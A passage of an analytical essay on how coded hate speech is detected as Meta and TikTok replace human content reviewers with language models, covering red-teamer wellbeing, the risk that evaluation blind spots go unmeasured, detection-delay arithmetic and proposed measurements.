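Red-teamers help to make harmful material, whereas moderators mostly look at what others have made. Pendse and colleagues argue that this active role carries risks of its own. The most relevant evidence they cite is a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a simulated learner, although they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker, but still measurable, when she communicated only through text. This is evidence against the idea that pretending to abuse a chatbot must be harmless, although a brief reaction in a laboratory is not a lasting injury.

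Red-teamers in the *AURA* research reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and the better they were at the job, the worse they felt about themselves. Crowdworkers in an early Anthropic study, however, felt positive about similar tasks. The difference may reflect the topics they tested, how long they did the work or how freely they could stop. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

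Kim and colleagues measured some of these effects before and after their 45-minute task. Distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. Yet 14 wanted more time for the task, and participants said that protecting others gave them a sense of agency.

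The study had no control group and did not measure whether the distress lasted. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical interviews to assess moderators' mental health and warned that red-teamers could face similar risks. But nobody had assessed the moderators before they started the job, so it could not rule out earlier problems as a cause.

Choosing testers for their experience can also become unfair. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said employers did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work and gradually steered people from marginalised groups towards harmful content. One said women had ended up doing all the testing for AI pornography. An employer could justify each assignment by the tester's knowledge and still give most of the distressing work to people who are already targets of abuse.

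### Protecting testers

Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and excluded seven. Participants knew the risks beforehand and could stop at any time with full pay. They received $38 for two to two and a half hours. Researchers trained in counselling watched for distress, and the session included a break, a guided meditation and a debriefing. These precautions made distress easier to notice and respond to, but did not prevent it.

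Commercial contractors offer some similar measures. Scale AI told AFP (2025), the French news agency, that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task partway, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The right to stop helps less when workers are paid only for finished tasks. A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia who works for five platforms told AFP that she earned 5 to 25 US cents a task. Kenya, like many countries, has no law regulating data annotation, so workers there depend largely on what the company chooses to offer.

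Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers borrow "de-roling" from actors, who use it to separate themselves from a disturbing character. A red-teamer could keep a separate computer profile for the work, then close it and talk to colleagues about how the role felt. Managers could also vary the subjects that each person tests. This would reduce each person's exposure to any one kind of abuse, although it might leave too few testers who know a particular code well. Training several people in each code would help with both problems.

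Testers also need support from someone they trust. After Sama announced mass layoffs in Kenya, a worker called Grace told Tech Policy Press, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that the counsellors on offer had lunch with senior managers. Pendse and colleagues propose employing current or former red-teamers to spot distress in colleagues and direct them to help. They also suggest that testers from different companies meet to discuss how the work affects them, because confidentiality agreements cover the weaknesses they find but may not stop them from talking about their feelings.

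## What happens to new codes when models replace reviewers

The job cuts at Covalen came as Meta was preparing to hand much of its content review to language models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published on 19 March, the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80. Meta also says the new systems can understand "rapidly changing and regionally-specific code words, emoji meanings, and slang". In a newsroom post on the same plan, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors as it introduced the systems "over the next few years".

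Before deploying a model, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The company says it switches to the model only when it has consistently done better than current methods. People will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most difficult decisions, including final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts.

The results Meta published with the plan cover other problems. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another reduced user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. A third caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This last result is the most relevant because people often solicit in code, but Meta doesn't report how many of those posts were coded.

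Meta illustrates the systems' grasp of nuance with a fake sporting goods shop that one of them detected from a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Combining such clues is useful, but none of them has a hidden meaning that only members of a community would know.

### From half of reviews to nine in ten

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of Meta's human review requests. heise online's summary of the report, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, says models would handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Social Media Today's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) didn't mention that the figure applied only to certain types of content, which made the plan sound larger than it was.

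Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason. It said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, these results come from tests conducted since March.

These are good results, but they are averages, and new codes are so rare that they barely affect an average. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules and ten of them use a new code. Reviewers find 700 of the 1,000, including five of the coded posts. A model that finds 770 catches 10% more violations than the reviewers, even if it misses all ten coded posts.

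Some employees thought Meta was moving too fast. They said that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism. heise online also reports that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark model. Models trained on different text may recognize different slang, so Meta would need to repeat any test of coded language after such a switch.

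The overview of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year credits language models with one improvement, a fall in the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook. Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that break the rule, and it fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. For hateful conduct, Meta publishes prevalence, how much content it acted on, what share of that it found before users reported it, how much users appealed, and how much it restored. None of these measures separates coded abuse from open abuse.

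The closest later development concerns child abuse. In October Meta announced a language model to detect "signposting", in which an apparently harmless advertisement directs people to illegal material on another website. The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that Meta had also improved its checks on where advertisements lead, and was using AI to search for material that earlier systems had missed. Checking the destination is a good way around coded wording, because the system can find the harm without decoding the advertisement. It would not help with a racist joke that contains no link. The newspaper gives no accuracy figures for the model.

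On 4 December, Meta (2026) said it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. That figure does not show whether Meta's systems recognised any coded language, so the company's claim about changing code words still depends on results for other kinds of content. The autumn figures also do not show how close Meta has come to nine in ten.

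### TikTok's cuts in Malaysia, Berlin and London

TikTok began replacing moderators earlier. It laid off 500 employees in Malaysia in 2024, midian182 reported in *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI* on the technology site TechSpot. In July 2025 workers in Berlin went on strike for a day over a plan to replace about 150 people and close TikTok's trust and safety department there. Later that year TikTok announced cuts in London, where the Communication Workers Union (CWU) expected about 300 people to lose their jobs.

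TikTok said the London cuts were part of a global reorganisation that would concentrate work in regional centres such as Lisbon and Dublin and use language models more. John Chadfield, a CWU organiser, said the company's goal was "to have it all done by AI". The announcement came a week before the London staff were due to vote on joining a union, and the CWU accused TikTok of union-busting.

If TikTok is moving some of the work, people may still review British posts, but from another country. A reviewer in Lisbon can speak excellent English and still miss an insult that started in a London school. The published accounts don't describe how TikTok planned to keep what the departing moderators knew.

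TikTok told the Financial Times that AI identifies and removes over 85% of the content it takes down for breaking its guidelines. That figure covers only removed content, so it doesn't measure how much abuse the company misses. If neither software nor people recognise a code, posts that use it stay up and the figure doesn't change.

### How errors on new codes could go unmeasured

Comparing a model with experienced reviewers is a sensible test as long as the reviewers know the codes in the test posts. The test could become unreliable for codes that appear after most reviewers have left, because those who remain would see fewer ordinary posts and have fewer colleagues to tell them about strange expressions. They might label a post that uses a new code as harmless, and their label would count as the right answer in the test.

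The table shows how such a test would score a model on a hostile post that uses a new code.

| Do the experts know the code? | Does the model remove the post? | Score in the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct | Correct removal |
| Yes | No | Missed harm | Missed harm |
| No | No | Correct | Missed harm |
| No | Yes | Wrongful removal | Correct removal |

In the third row, the test misses an error. The fourth row may be worse over time, because the test marks a model wrong for recognising something the experts missed. If Meta retrained the model on the experts' labels, the model could learn to leave such posts up.

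Meta says it monitors its models continuously after deployment, but monitoring has the same weakness if it relies on the same experts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much a measurement can depend on who labels the content. In late 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked, which affected how they labelled the sample.

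Meta also said it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could improve the figures by making larger samples affordable. But if the model that measures abuse misses the same codes as the model that removes it, the missed posts will be neither removed nor counted. Suppose hateful posts make up 0.02% of views and a new code that both models miss adds another 0.01%. The true figure would rise by half, to 0.03%, while the published figure stayed at 0.02%.

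The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that threats to American lawmakers on Facebook rose sharply after Meta relaxed its moderation. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both claims could be true, since abuse of a few hundred politicians can grow without changing a figure for the whole platform. But Meta's reply is weak evidence about coded abuse, because prevalence includes only abuse that the sample's labellers can recognise.

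Users could alert Meta to a code that its experts and models have missed. Their reports matter more now because Meta has relied mainly on them to find hateful content since January 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. But people who enjoy a dogwhistle won't report it, and its targets may not know what it means. A report also helps only if its reviewer understands the complaint. Hundreds of reports did not get the Knin cartoon removed.

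Meta reportedly trained its language models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. Appeals are usually good training data because someone has looked at a disputed post again, but reviewers made most of their mistakes about the Knin cartoon on appeal.

This problem with Meta's tests is a prediction based on how the company describes them, and nobody outside Meta has shown that it exists. Whether the prediction holds depends on how many experts stay and what work they do. Meta says it plans to strengthen its specialised internal team. But *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included people from its integrity teams, who deal with abuse and manipulation. APC is particularly worried about countries where Meta has already failed to stop online abuse from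 turning into violence.

### Why models might still do better

Models are replacing reviewers who were often poor at recognising unfamiliar language, such as children's slang or, for reviewers in Nairobi, Tanzanian usage. A platform may therefore lose less knowledge when they leave than one would expect from their job titles.

A language model has read text from far more communities than any review team could follow. It can also learn some codes from a few examples, as Llama 3.3 did with terms from the Incels forum. Because the same model is available for every post, Meta would not have to find a Portuguese speaker for a Brazilian post, which it failed to do in one of the Oversight Board's emoji cases. It could also increase capacity in a language during an election without months of recruitment.

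However, processing a language is easier than understanding how people use it. A model that translates standard Arabic perfectly may still misread an insult from Casablanca. Meta's 98% figure refers to the languages its systems can process, and the company has not published how accurate those systems are in each language.

Updating a policy-following classifier can also be much quicker than retraining thousands of people, because a sentence added to its policy takes effect everywhere at once. The operator can then rerun the classifier on older posts, which would be far too much work for people.

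A model that can search the internet may find an explanation of a code that appeared after its training ended. Meta has not said whether its moderation models search the internet. Search would work best for codes that a journalist or campaign group had already explained, and would be least useful in a code's first days, when only insiders know it. Abusers could also exploit search by publishing innocent explanations of a code for the model to find.

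There is also a good argument for changing what human experts do. If models handled the simple cases, a smaller team could spend an afternoon reading a forum, talking to the people its users target and writing an explanation of its codes. The team would probably learn more about new codes than reviewers did under the old system, as long as the company gave them that time and somebody sent them the right posts.

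Choosing which posts to send to an expert is difficult, because a model will not send a coded post that it mistakes for an ordinary one. It may flag made-up words and strange strings of emoji as odd without decoding them, but it is less likely to notice a dogwhistle.

### How long a new code goes uncovered

The disagreement is partly about time. Suppose people use a code evenly for 12 weeks and then abandon it. If a platform takes n weeks to notice the code and a weeks to add it to its rules or models, and catches every use after that, the share of use it misses is

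uncovered share = (n + a) / 12

If a platform takes three weeks to notice a code and three more to add it, the share is 6/12, so half of the code's use goes uncovered. The table shows how this share changes when a platform shortens one delay or lengthens the other. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Approach | Weeks to notice | Weeks to add | Use uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 50% |
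| A model that reads a written policy, updated the same day | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Insiders who report the code within a week | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 8% |
| Same-day updates, but fewer people looking for codes | 6 | 0 | 50% |

As the last row shows, if losing reviewers doubles the time Meta takes to notice a code, Meta loses everything it gained from instant updates. If noticing takes only one week longer, Meta is still better off than before, with 33% uncovered.

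Experienced reviewers and insiders mainly shorten the time it takes to notice a code, while policy-following classifiers shorten the time it takes to add it. Search can shorten either, depending on whether anyone has published an explanation. A model that works out a code from context avoids both delays for the posts it catches. If it caught 40% of uses from the first day, the uncovered share at the starting point would fall from 50% to 30%. For dogwhistles, 40% may be optimistic, since GPT-5.6 sol did little better than that with new Korean words, which at least looked unfamiliar.

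Real codes are rarely used so evenly. If use is heaviest at the start and falls steadily to zero over the 12 weeks, the share of use in the first t weeks is 1 − (1 − t/12)². A six-week delay then misses 75% of the use, and a three-week delay misses 44%. Noticing a code early therefore matters most when it spreads suddenly, for example during a riot or a football tournament.

Abusers may also change the code once a platform starts blocking it. If they switch two weeks after enforcement begins, each code lasts n + a + 2 weeks, and the platform misses (n + a) / (n + a + 2) of its use. It misses 75% with a six-week delay and 60% with same-day updates. The platform would have to notice and add each code in less than two weeks to catch more than half its use. Running the model on older posts helps to find the abuse it missed, but many people will have seen those posts by then.

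Even after an update adds a code, the model can miss some hostile uses of it. If it recognises only 70% of them, a six-week delay before the update leaves 65% of all hostile uses undetected. An operator could raise that recognition rate by telling the model to flag the expression wherever it appears, but this would also remove harmless posts.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Detection delay would be the most useful figure to publish. For a sample of codes, a platform could find when each first appeared in its records with a hostile meaning, when someone at the company first recognised it, and when enforcement began. Reporting the time to recognition and the time from recognition to enforcement separately would show whether faster updates had made up for slower noticing. A platform could learn even more by comparing these delays between languages where models have replaced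 most reviewers and languages where people still do the work, although the languages would also differ in other ways.

Platforms should also measure how much harm is missed when posts use newly coined terms or old words with new meanings. They would need people outside the company who know the codes to label the posts, since the staff who write the rules might miss the same codes as the model. The sample must include posts that neither the model flagged nor users reported, because otherwise it would miss the codes that everyone overlooked.

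A purely random sample would have to be large. If one post in 1,000 contains a new code, a random sample of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing none. With 3,000 posts, the chance falls to about 5%. A smaller sample could work if it combined random posts with posts from communities where insiders expect new codes to appear. Meta could also have its remaining experts regularly review ordinary posts so they continue to see how people write.

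Wrongful removals need separate figures for each dialect and community. Meta reports that its enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. If one dialect accounted for 2% of Facebook's removals and only 60% of those were correct, the overall figure would be 0.6 percentage points lower than without that dialect. Speakers of that dialect would have a serious complaint, but the average would hide it. Precision also doesn't measure missed abuse, because a model that ignored every new code could still be right about the posts it removed.

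The choice of denominator can make error rates look very small. Meta had earlier reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items people produced in a quarter. That could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. The precision figure is more useful for judging reviewers or models because it compares their mistakes with the decisions they made.

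A platform could also have a model, experienced reviewers and insiders judge the same new posts, and repeat the test every few months as more reviewers leave. It would have to start before the reviewers leave, because it can't find out later how they would have judged codes that appeared after they left.
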